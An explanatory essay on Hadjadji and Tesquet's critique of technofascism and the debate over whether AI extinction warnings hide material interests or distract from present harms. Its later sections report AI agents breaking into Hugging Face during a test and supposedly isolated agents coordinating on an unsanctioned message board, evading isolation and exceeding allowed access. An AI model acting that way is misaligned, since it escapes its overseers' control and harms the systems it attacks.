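# Nastasia Hadjadji on apocalyptic AI narratives and the power of tech elites

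## Hadjadji's book and her argument that ideology hides material interests

Nastasia Hadjadji is a French journalist who covers the political economy of digital technology. With Olivier Tesquet, an investigative reporter at the weekly *Télérama*, she wrote *Apocalypse Nerds* (Éditions Divergences, September 2025), whose subtitle translates as "how the techno-fascists took power". The book is about the American technology investors, executives and ideologues who gathered around Donald Trump's second administration. They often talk about decadence, salvation and the end of an age, and Hadjadji argues that this talk hides ordinary business interests. She did not set out to answer whether the same is true of another kind of apocalyptic talk that has spread through the industry, the warning that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity.

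That warning concerns an existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI safety advocates, whom critics often call "doomers", hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and they want research or law to prevent it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the bluntest. He warns in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI. Some AI executives share at least part of this fear. The head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, signed a public statement in 2023 acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". Accelerationists, by contrast, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation. A prominent example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"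 in 2023. Both camps produce apocalyptic narratives, meaning religious or technological accounts that place the present just before an end of the world or a total transformation.

### From Bitcoin to technofascism

Hadjadji came to the subject through cryptocurrency. Her earlier book, *No Crypto* (2023), attacks Bitcoin and its imitators and already uses much of her later method. In *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, a long review for the journal *Contretemps*, Haupterl describes how Hadjadji takes "decentralisation", a word that enthusiasts treat as plainly good, and reads it as code for a world in which deregulated markets run collective life. She contrasts the word with the industry itself, in which five companies control 85 per cent of the Bitcoin network's computing power. Companies that "mine" cryptocurrency run the energy-hungry computations that validate transactions, and they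 burden Texans in four ways. They receive tax exemptions, make electricity more expensive, collect compensation from the state for switching off when hot weather strains the grid, and cause power cuts, or the risk of them, when they don't switch off.

Haupterl is sympathetic to Hadjadji but notes a weakness in her argument. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, cut its energy use by almost 100 per cent when it changed its method of validation. Hadjadji kept her conclusion anyway, appealing to the rebound effect, the tendency of greener equipment to encourage more equipment. Her other charges against crypto do not depend on its electricity use. But because she asks readers to judge an industry by its material footprint, she ought to say what follows when that footprint shrinks so much.

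In the same research, Hadjadji traces the cypherpunks' drift from the counterculture towards the libertarian right. These programmers campaigned for privacy through encryption, and their mailing list, which dated from 1992, included both Julian Assange and Andreessen. *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), an interview with Henri Verdier and Jean-Louis Missika for the online review *La Grande Conversation*, continues this history. In it, Hadjadji says that her work on crypto showed her an old reactionary tradition in Silicon Valley that the region's progressive reputation had obscured.

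Tesquet defines technofascism, the term he and Hadjadji use, as the meeting of authoritarian libertarianism with a fascist exercise of state power. He says that from the 1980s and 1990s, American libertarians, too marginal to get far alone, allied themselves with the right wing of the Republican Party. They kept their faith in the market and added a hierarchical, segregationist idea of society. Hadjadji gives technology a larger part, saying that modern technology and its tools reshape historical fascism and drive a counter-revolution against the nation state and democratic deliberation. Technofascists would keep only the state's repressive apparatus, which they would automate and privatise. *Philo aux Bains* (AUBP, 2025), the notice for a talk the two gave in Geneva, describes a state that reprograms itself like a start-up.

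Verdier told the authors that some people won't open their book because its title contains the word "fascist". Hadjadji replied that fascism is a process as well as a regime, and that circumstances can restart this process in hybrid or mutant forms. This definition makes the term flexible, perhaps too flexible, since it is hard to say where such a process is definitely absent.

Hadjadji traces "apocalypse" to an article that Peter Thiel, the investor behind the data-analysis company Palantir, published in the *Financial Times* in January 2025. Thiel used the word in its Greek sense of revelation rather than its common sense of final chaos. In Hadjadji's reading, he wants to supply the instruments of a revelation that would lead to an anti-democratic order, whose beginnings he already finances. Tesquet defines apocalypse as the interval between time and its end, which he compares to venture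 capital, where an investor backs a hundred ideas in the hope that one makes a fortune. Neither sense refers to human extinction. The book's title also alludes to the film *Apocalypse Now*.

### The veil argument

When Verdier asked whether ideology had taken on a new importance in Washington, Tesquet spoke of an eschatological moment, one preoccupied with the end times. Hadjadji then offered what she called a more Marxist reading, arguing that ideology hides material interests.

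Hadjadji argues that tech elites' overinvestment in ideology also serves to distract from a strategy of financial conquest. They run companies, and some run technological empires that together are more powerful than many states. Yet they also put a remarkable amount of effort into ideas. Thiel, for example, draws on biblical references and, in her phrase, spiritualises politics. "As often, ideology serves as a veil," she concludes. Much later in the conversation, she says that critics faced with abstraction and metaphysics should look at what these men will leave behind: ever more and ever larger data centres, extraction without limit, and infrastructure that private owners integrate more and more tightly. She says resistance should focus on these material things, and thinks the book should have made this clearer.

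Hadjadji says in the interview that the leading tech bosses really do believe in transcendence through the machine, and in a transhumanism that would overcome the limits of mind, body and planet. Her argument that ideology hides material interests does not accuse them of lying, because they can believe these ideas and also profit from them.

She is less careful when she says the religious talk *aims* to divert the gaze. That implies a plan, which is hard to prove against someone who also believes what he says. A weaker claim, that the talk diverts attention whether or not anyone intends it to, would be easier to defend. Supporting it would require evidence of what journalists, voters and legislators actually focus on, which Thiel's investments don't provide.

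Hadjadji's own example is Palantir. She says Thiel wants to advance the interests of the companies he has invested in, above all Palantir, which she describes as the leader in surveillance and says now works at nearly every level of the American government, especially in defence. She says Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also want a share of the defence budget, and she calls defence their leading source of growth. She gives no figures for this, and it is hard to believe for Meta at least, which has long earned nearly all its revenue from advertising.

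Palantir is the stronger case, and Tesquet provides the details. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, helped finance the company at the start, and Palantir now has a growing partnership with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Tesquet says Palantir sells the capacity to make sense of data, so a customer who leaves keeps the data but loses the means of using them. He cites a dispute with the New York police as an example. Palantir therefore has an obvious interest in governments handing over their powers of analysis and decision, and Thiel's preference for a strong, automated state, free of deliberation, fits that interest closely.

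The policies Thiel believes in also benefit his holdings, so the example cannot show whether belief or profit comes first. A case where the two conflict would help show whether the ideology is sincere or hides material interests, but neither author offers one.

Tesquet's account of Palantir complicates Hadjadji's argument that ideology hides material interests. He says that the company has stopped hiding its direction and that its chief executive, Alex Karp, publicly supports Trump's harder line on migration. He even calls Palantir "a theory of the state". If he is right, the ideology is part of the product and isn't hiding a separate business interest. Another of his examples fits Hadjadji's argument better. He says people dwell on Thiel's seminars about the Antichrist and pay less attention to Thiel's recent investment in uranium enrichment, which Tesquet connects with the AI industry's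 demand for energy. In this case, the apocalyptic talk might plausibly obscure a material interest.

### Objections from inside and outside the interview

Verdier answered the veil argument by saying that the ideology works and sets masses in motion. This is a problem for the metaphor, because a veil only conceals. Even a muddled doctrine can move people. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2026) of A. Miranda's book on neoreaction, the anti-democratic current around the blogger Curtis Yarvin, the movement's theory often lacks coherence, yet Miranda credits it with helping to restructure the political space of democracies. Durand Folco (2026) goes further in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*. He cites *Apocalypse Nerds* among the works that developed the concept of technofascism, but he argues that the alliance between Silicon Valley's oligarchs and Trump's base could not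 exist without a common political vision or a shared story.

Hadjadji and Tesquet disagree with him there, since both think common enemies hold the coalition together better than common principles do. But their explanation also treats ideology as a cause. Hadjadji says the promise of restoring America and the naming of enemies, from immigrants to Greta Thunberg, bind the technology bosses to Trump's voters, and both of these are ideas. The veil argument therefore holds only if hiding material interests is one of several functions of ideology, which is roughly what her "also" allowed.

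Missika objected on different grounds, saying that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other executives rallied to Trump out of pragmatism. He said those executives would adapt if the Democrats won power back in fair midterm elections. Tesquet partly agreed. He said that Steve Bannon and other nationalists mistrust the technology elite for the same reason, and that they regard the public loyalty of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as a mere token but count Thiel as a central ideological figure of the movement. The Stanford professor Adrian Daub, in Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026), describes the radicalisation of a small class of billionaires and rejects the idea that the technology world as a whole has changed its politics. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, likewise warns that the sector is not a single ideological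 bloc.

Missika's objection supports Hadjadji's belief that interests drive the industry, since a materialist would expect executives to change sides when power changes hands. But it also narrows her argument about religious and metaphysical language. Opportunists of this kind have no grand doctrine to hide behind, so the argument applies to only a handful of men, with Thiel as the main example.

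Tesquet's own view implicitly challenges Hadjadji's argument. He says that when members of the tech elite speak of civilisational collapse, they are expressing anxiety about a present that they experience as an existential threat. The end of the world they announce often merges with the prospect of their own end. He also sees jubilation, because politics is going their way, but with a diffuse fear beneath it. Hadjadji can accept all of this, since sincere dread may still be useful to a business. But frightened people may act against their financial interests, and a critic who looks only at their investments won't expect that.

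Grégory Chatonsky, an artist who works with digital media, makes a further criticism in his essay *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*. He does not name Hadjadji or Tesquet, but objects to the word "technofascism" as media and activists use it. He argues that the word reduces technology to an instrument of a fascism that existed before it, which preserves the comforting idea that technology is a neutral tool in bad hands. He also argues that some critics of technofascism slip into denouncing technology in general, applying the label to everything from private cities to TikTok's recommendation algorithm until it no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

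The first complaint mostly does not apply to Hadjadji, who says that technology recomposes fascism, although her book also describes an algorithmic regime that catalyses a fascism "already there". The second applies better, because she makes the sweeping claim that the old Marxist hope of emancipation through technology is completely obsolete and mistaken under present conditions. Yet the targets she names are specific companies, buildings and bills. Chatonsky's alternative is bolder than anything in her argument. He holds that the ideas of Yarvin and Thiel emerge from the mathematical properties of computation itself, so that Thiel's remark that freedom and democracy are incompatible formalises an optimisation problem. He does not demonstrate this. If it were true, there would be little room for ideology to hide material interests, since the doctrine and the machinery would be the same thing.

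### What Hadjadji says about AI

In the interview, Hadjadji talks about AI mainly as property and as a consumer of resources. Verdier said he preferred to avoid a political analysis of AI and concentrate on its owners, because he thought the technology was not the problem. She answered that a handful of companies produce most of it. She wants the left to openly oppose a system of organised predation, by which she means gigantic investments, the capture of resources, and data centres in towns where energy bills soar, all to feed a closed-loop economy. When a data centre opens in the United States, she says, the price of electricity rises and households bear the cost. She had made the same charge against crypto miners in Texas, but here she states it as a general rule, without naming a town or an amount. She does not propose to stop researchers at the CNRS, France's public research body, or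 people who try to build local AI.

She also mentions the elite's faith in uploading brains into machines and conquering death. She mentions neither extinction by AI nor alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The outline of a podcast with both authors, Trench Tech (2025), covers similar topics: migration policy, surveillance, platforms and the privatisation of state functions.

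The closest link between the book and AI risk is a bookshop's notice for an evening with the authors, Café-Librairie Michèle Firk's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025). The hosts place Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the idea of existential risk, in the same "sinister gallery of nerds" as Thiel, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They add that neoreactionaries, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and effective accelerationists share common political ground. These are the hosts' words, and they group together people who disagree about whether the world should speed AI up or slow it down.

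Hadjadji makes the veil argument about other people, so applying it to warnings about AI is therefore an inference, and it fits them only loosely. Thiel's apocalypse is a revelation that leads to an order he wants, while Soares describes an ending he wants to prevent. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, does treat the AI warnings as apocalyptic prophecy, finds them no different from earlier prophecies, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. That reading is closer to Tesquet's point about dread than to Hadjadji's about balance sheets, and it is a poor guide to policy, because a prediction can resemble an old myth and still be correct. To extend Hadjadji's argument to the warnings, a critic would have to show who profits from them, given that the people issuing them include both the head of an AI company and campaigners who want such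 companies to slow down or stop.

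## Whose interests apocalyptic accounts of AI serve

Thiel has his own view of whose interests warnings about AI serve. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. Someone leaked recordings to the press. According to The Week's *Religion*, which summarises the *Washington Post*'s reporting, Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who could destroy America and bring about a global totalitarian regime. Fortune (2026) adds that he grouped Greta Thunberg with the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author.

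Thiel has since published the theory in an essay with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel and Wolfe borrow from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a humanitarian and a pacifist whom the world gladly follows. Their modern Antichrist is an administrator who cites climate change, nuclear war and AI to justify sweeping powers. In their account, the people who raise the alarm need not intend this outcome. They sincerely call for treaties and moratoriums, governments build institutions to enforce them, and a later ruler takes over those institutions.

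In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel granted that both nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential. But he thinks people fear catastrophe so much that they overlook the tyranny they might accept to prevent it. He also thinks stagnation leads to conflict, and he sees AI as almost the only available source of growth.

Safety advocates such as Soares and Yudkowsky hold nearly the opposite view from Thiel. They see AI as the danger and want international restraint, which is the catastrophe Thiel fears. A critic who attacks "apocalyptic AI talk" in general is therefore attacking two groups that disagree with each other.

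Hadjadji's claim that ideology hides material interests fits Thiel's account much better than theirs. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, including those who want Palantir to explain its surveillance algorithms. A writer for Arc reduces the lectures to the claim that "the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Tesquet complains that the lectures draw attention away from Thiel's investment in uranium enrichment, although he accepts that the ideas of such a powerful man deserve study.

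Thiel has openly argued against regulation on political and economic grounds for thirty years, and his lectures make that position harder to dispute. As Lichtenberg points out, nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith once regulators are said to serve the Antichrist.

The interview with Hadjadji and Tesquet included no case where Thiel's beliefs conflict with his profits, but the lectures come close to one. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls them surprisingly libertarian and full of warnings about government overreach. Someone who fears government overreach might be expected to avoid selling surveillance tools to governments, but Palantir sells them. Thiel could answer that he fears a single world government and does not object to a strong American one, so the case is suggestive at best.

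Thiel repeated the lectures in Nashville in the autumn of 2026. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that he accused both men of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. He said the pope needed a popular cause to distract from the Church's child abuse scandals. Hadjadji makes the same kind of argument about Thiel. Tuddenham also notes that Thiel's hard line increasingly separates him from the people building AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him.

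### Fear as marketing

Executives may warn about their own product because the warnings help to sell it. In *What is 'AI Anxiety'?* (2023), the sociologist Antonio Casilli argued that the panic about AI was not spontaneous. He said that AI's producers often spread the alarm themselves because it makes the technology seem beyond human control and gives it an almost magical aura.

Casilli was talking mostly about jobs. He described earlier waves of anxiety over the question-answering "expert systems" of the late 1980s, during the 1990s debate about the end of work, and after a 2013 Oxford study predicted the loss of 47 per cent of American jobs by 2030. In 2023 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, suggested that ChatGPT could take over a tenth of the tasks of 80 per cent of American employees. Casilli thought such predictions ignored law, politics and social conflict. In his view, OpenAI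 wanted to beat its competitors and had no plan to abolish work or humanity.

This history only partly supports him. Jeremy Rifkin and the sociologist Dominique Méda, his examples from the 1990s, were not selling AI, and neither were the Oxford researchers. Only in the case of the 2023 study did a company clearly help spread the alarm. The record fits another explanation at least as well, in which fear of machines keeps returning and companies sometimes use it.

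Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), she attributes talk of it to big companies that have invested too much to turn back. She expects the public to call some people charlatans when the bubble bursts.

Like Hadjadji, Devillers starts with financial interests. But Hadjadji thinks the leading bosses are sincere, so "charlatan" is the wrong word for them. Devillers calls herself very pro-technology and hopes researchers will find better designs, while Hadjadji wants the left to oppose the industry's expansion.

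The marketing argument works only if fear attracts some buyer, and it does not seem to attract the public. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on AI researchers in San Francisco, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in June 2026 that people weigh faster emails against a technology that might take their jobs and kill everyone, and it doesn't feel like a good trade. She finds the backlash understandable when executives speak openly about the risks and carry on anyway. Investors and armies may react differently, since they might want to own a machine that could overpower humanity, but neither Casilli nor Devillers offers evidence about them.

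### Whether the companies exaggerate AI's power

Devillers's argument also depends on a technical premise. She said in November 2025 that language models were reaching saturation, could not produce a plan of action and would remain reactive. Many others were saying similar things. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August after enormous publicity, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how it disappointed many users. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor in the White House, said events had disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do whatever humans can.

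In 2025, the claim that others exaggerated AI's power suited investors who opposed regulation. Anyone who distrusts warnings about AI because they suit AI companies has the same reason to distrust that claim.

A year later, the premise that AI systems can only react looks weak. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

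Progress has also sped up. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither finding shows that AI could cause human extinction, but critics can no longer dismiss the warnings by saying that AI doesn't work.

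In May 2026 Regnauld reached a related conclusion from within France's tech-critical left. He borrows the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury's distinction between functionalist criticism, which is that a system is ineffective or that people won't accept it, and normative criticism, which is based on justice, autonomy and the good life. Regnauld writes that part of the functionalist criticism of AI is already out of play ("déjà hors jeu").

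His reasons are more social than technical. The French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, and language models are already changing the pace of work and the balance of power in many occupations. He expects these uses to remain entrenched even if a financial bubble bursts.

Regnauld criticises safety advocates who see a halt or a moratorium as the only answer to AI and do not challenge the capitalist order that finances it. He would rather unions, public services and local authorities deliberate about which uses society needs. He also wants a right not to digitise some activities, and democratic control of the infrastructure that society cannot leave to the market or authoritarian states.

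Hadjadji's argument holds up better against his criticism than Devillers's does. Her complaints about electricity bills and private ownership don't depend on the models working badly. If anything, they become more serious when the models work well.

### Shared beliefs and private refuges

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the explanation in a shared set of beliefs. In a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*, they group seven ideologies as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope for technology that will transform human beings or carry intelligence into space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around writers such as Yudkowsky, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Gebru and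 Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AGI. They group people who promise an AI utopia with people who fear extinction, since both believe AGI is possible and could be wonderful.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, similarly criticises the academic study of existential risk. He points to a 2002 essay in which Bostrom counted it as an existential failure if humanity never reached technological maturity or never spread beyond Earth. By that standard, a sustainable and fair society that makes no major technological progress is a catastrophe, as is a nuclear holocaust. This definition might understandably appeal to a technology company. It is also much broader than the fear that AI will kill everyone, which a person can hold without wanting to colonise space.

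Hadjadji agrees with Gebru and Torres about transhumanism, and Hadjadji and Tesquet also describe a eugenic aim in Silicon Valley's interest in made-to-measure children. But Gebru and Torres think these beliefs help explain why companies are trying to build AGI at all, whereas Hadjadji sees financial interests as the main cause.

The acronym is useful as intellectual history, but it predicts political positions badly. Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Anyone who groups accelerationists and safety advocates together has to explain why they want opposite laws. Grba at least concedes that neither effective altruism nor existential risk studies is monolithic.

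Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor offer a third account in *The rise of end times fascism*, an April 2025 essay in *The Guardian*. They argue that the far right and much of the tech elite have given up on a liveable future for everyone. These people expect collapse, help cause it, and plan to survive it in fortified nations, private cities, bunkers or space colonies.

Hadjadji makes a similar point about territory. She thinks the tech elite sees in Venezuela and Greenland a chance to seize land and minerals for data centres and for "Freedom Cities", enclaves under private sovereignty. But in Klein and Taylor's account, the apocalyptic outlook is an open reason for the investments and conceals nothing, because someone who expects collapse will pay for a refuge.

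Their account describes Thiel's circle better than AI safety advocates. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to prevent the disaster for everyone, and if they are right about it, a bunker would be useless. The account may still apply to some AI researchers. Sun found that one motive for building advanced AI is to secure one's own future before a "permanent underclass" forms.

### Interest, sincerity and truth

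The fear of runaway AI predates the companies that supposedly profit from it, such as OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Grba, who has little sympathy for the idea, traces it to John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s. Two decades later, Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves. The companies may still have helped spread the fear, and Grba notes that existential risk studies attracted the technology industry's money in the first two decades of this century.

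Many people who voice the fear don't sell AI and want tighter rules for those who do. The twenty people interviewed for Obsolete's piece include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the highest prizes in their field for work on the methods behind current AI, and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Such people may gain attention, grants or book sales, but they can also suffer for their views. Sun says "doomer" is Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which discourages young researchers from working on safety.

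Even an obvious financial interest would not show that a warning is false. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Thelot comes close to it when he plays down AI warnings because they resemble old prophecies. Thiel's remark about the pope invites the same mistake, since Leo XIV could be trying to distract from scandals and still be right about AI.

A speaker's interests matter when the speaker asks for trust. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they have reason to discount what its maker says about it, as they would a drug company's account of its own trials.

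Amodei is the obvious test case because he both warns about AI and sells it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI increasingly helps to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents can do. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He mentions that critics accuse his company of hype and "doomerism". He also says a coordinated slowdown would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

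In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a 30-trillion-dollar market. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes, and the company went public that November. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

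That is a good reason to read the proposals sceptically, because a company in the lead has most to gain from a coordinated slowdown. It is a weaker objection to what Amodei says about the danger. His account of the Hugging Face attack might be self-serving, since OpenAI is a rival, but METR investigated the attack separately. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. That criticism weakens METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress more than its findings about OpenAI. Nobody can yet check Amodei's forecast about the internet, so his interest should count against him there.

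The share sale is weaker evidence about Amodei's sincerity than Karpf suggests. Amodei argues that if careful companies stayed out, they would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and a company that stays in needs money. But this reasoning could excuse almost any profitable decision, so his conduct cannot establish what he believes.

His employees' behaviour is better evidence. One of them quit over safety concerns days before the essay appeared, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Sun has also interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record, when they had nothing to sell. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Some AI researchers are building the technology even though they think it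 might kill everyone.

These interviews count against the idea that the fear is only a public performance. But Sun spoke partly to friends and acquaintances, and the near-consensus she found was about jobs. A smaller group told her they did not care whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that AI take over, views that are unlikely to be marketing.

Sun says her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI's capabilities are just marketing. To check, she consults companies, academics, policy specialists, both political parties and independent experts. When many of them agree on a danger, as she thinks they do about cyberattacks and biological weapons, it is probably not hype. Claims that AI could cause extinction don't meet this standard as easily, since Grba reports that experts strongly disagree about whether the evidence supports treating AI as an existential risk.

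## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction argument, a warning about extinction can do damage by drawing attention from other problems, even if it is sincere and correct. Many critics took up this argument in 2023, when scientists and executives began warning publicly about extinction. People have limited attention, and so do the foundations, newsrooms and legislatures that decide what to fund, report and regulate. Critics argue that society neglects the damage AI already does through surveillance, discrimination, exploited labour and data centres because talk of extinction takes attention that would otherwise go to these present harms.

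Extinction talk certainly gets attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", notes that the subject has come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. It is much harder to establish where that attention would otherwise go. Someone who reads an alarming article about extinction might have spent that time on something unrelated to AI, such as football. The article might also make that person curious about AI, including its other problems.

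Hadjadji's call to return to material reality resembles this argument, but her concern is that spectacle hides business, not that one worry about AI displaces another. A survey about AI harms can therefore test her claim only in part. People might keep worrying about biased algorithms after reading about extinction and still not know who owns the data centres. A direct test would show some people Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist and then ask what they know about Palantir's contracts.

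Hadjadji also wants critics to think about the future. In the interview she gave with Tesquet, she says that technofascists have captured the left's old ability to imagine utopias, and that the left urgently needs to rebuild it.

### Two critics of extinction talk

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that accountability should come before abstractions about general AI. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. It argues that once people assume superintelligence is coming, they debate how to align it and do not ask which systems society wants or who should build them.

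Loi and colleagues mainly criticise longtermist arithmetic, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including those of people not yet born. On this reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of saving a trillion future people is worth as much as saving ten billion for certain, which is more than everyone now alive, so no present harm can outweigh it. They conclude that work on near-term and long-term risks could inform each other in theory but will remain "structurally at odds" while longtermists calculate this way. They also distrust the probabilities, because surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened.

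The objection to counting future people is a good one against longtermism, but many warnings about extinction don't depend on counting them. Soares fears that AI will kill people who are alive today. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The objection to the probabilities applies to him, but it also applies to anyone confident that the risk is negligible.

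AlgorithmWatch prefers to investigate what AI systems do now. It develops methods to assess their effects on fundamental rights, and it reports on data centres and on the working conditions of people who train AI. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it tested language models' safeguards against election misinformation and found that the safeguards did not effectively protect regional candidates. Hadjadji would probably approve of much of this work, although AlgorithmWatch trusts rights and democratic procedure more than she does.

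The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow is more dismissive. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview from June 2026, he says longtermists want people to disregard the living in favour of artificial humans who may never exist. He also thinks stories about machines starting a nuclear war miss the point, because "the problem is the nukes." As a child he worried that an automated system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles. He says that danger never went away, but people stopped worrying about it some 30 years ago. This is also an argument about distraction, but the danger he considers neglected could itself cause human extinction.

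Doctorow's other complaint is closer to the argument that fear is marketing. He says investors will pay for an extraordinary technology, so critics who call AI extraordinary help to sell it. He says the same of people who call AI inherently immoral because of its investors or its environmental damage, so talk of present harms can also inflate the bubble. He prefers to call AI an ordinary technology, comparable to a plugin for a word processor. That comparison is hard to reconcile with what happened the following month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

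### Three experiments on readers

The best evidence on individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

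Participants in the main treatment groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

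The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about individual readers, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the results for immediate harms. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values are adjusted because the experiments tested many hypotheses.

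| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
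| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is an increase. The drop in perceived impact in Study 2 came very close, and a critic could fairly have cited it as evidence, but it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

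The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments also did not directly test the distraction argument, which depends on attention being scarce. Participants could rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but an editor with one front page has to choose between them. The experiments recorded reactions to a handful of headlines, while critics are worried about the effect of years of coverage.

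Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise people behind AI governance, report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have failed to do so for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is more likely to distract funders, journalists and politicians than voters.

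### Money, newsrooms and legislatures

The evidence about institutions is much weaker. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still describes the question as contested. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the argument about individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

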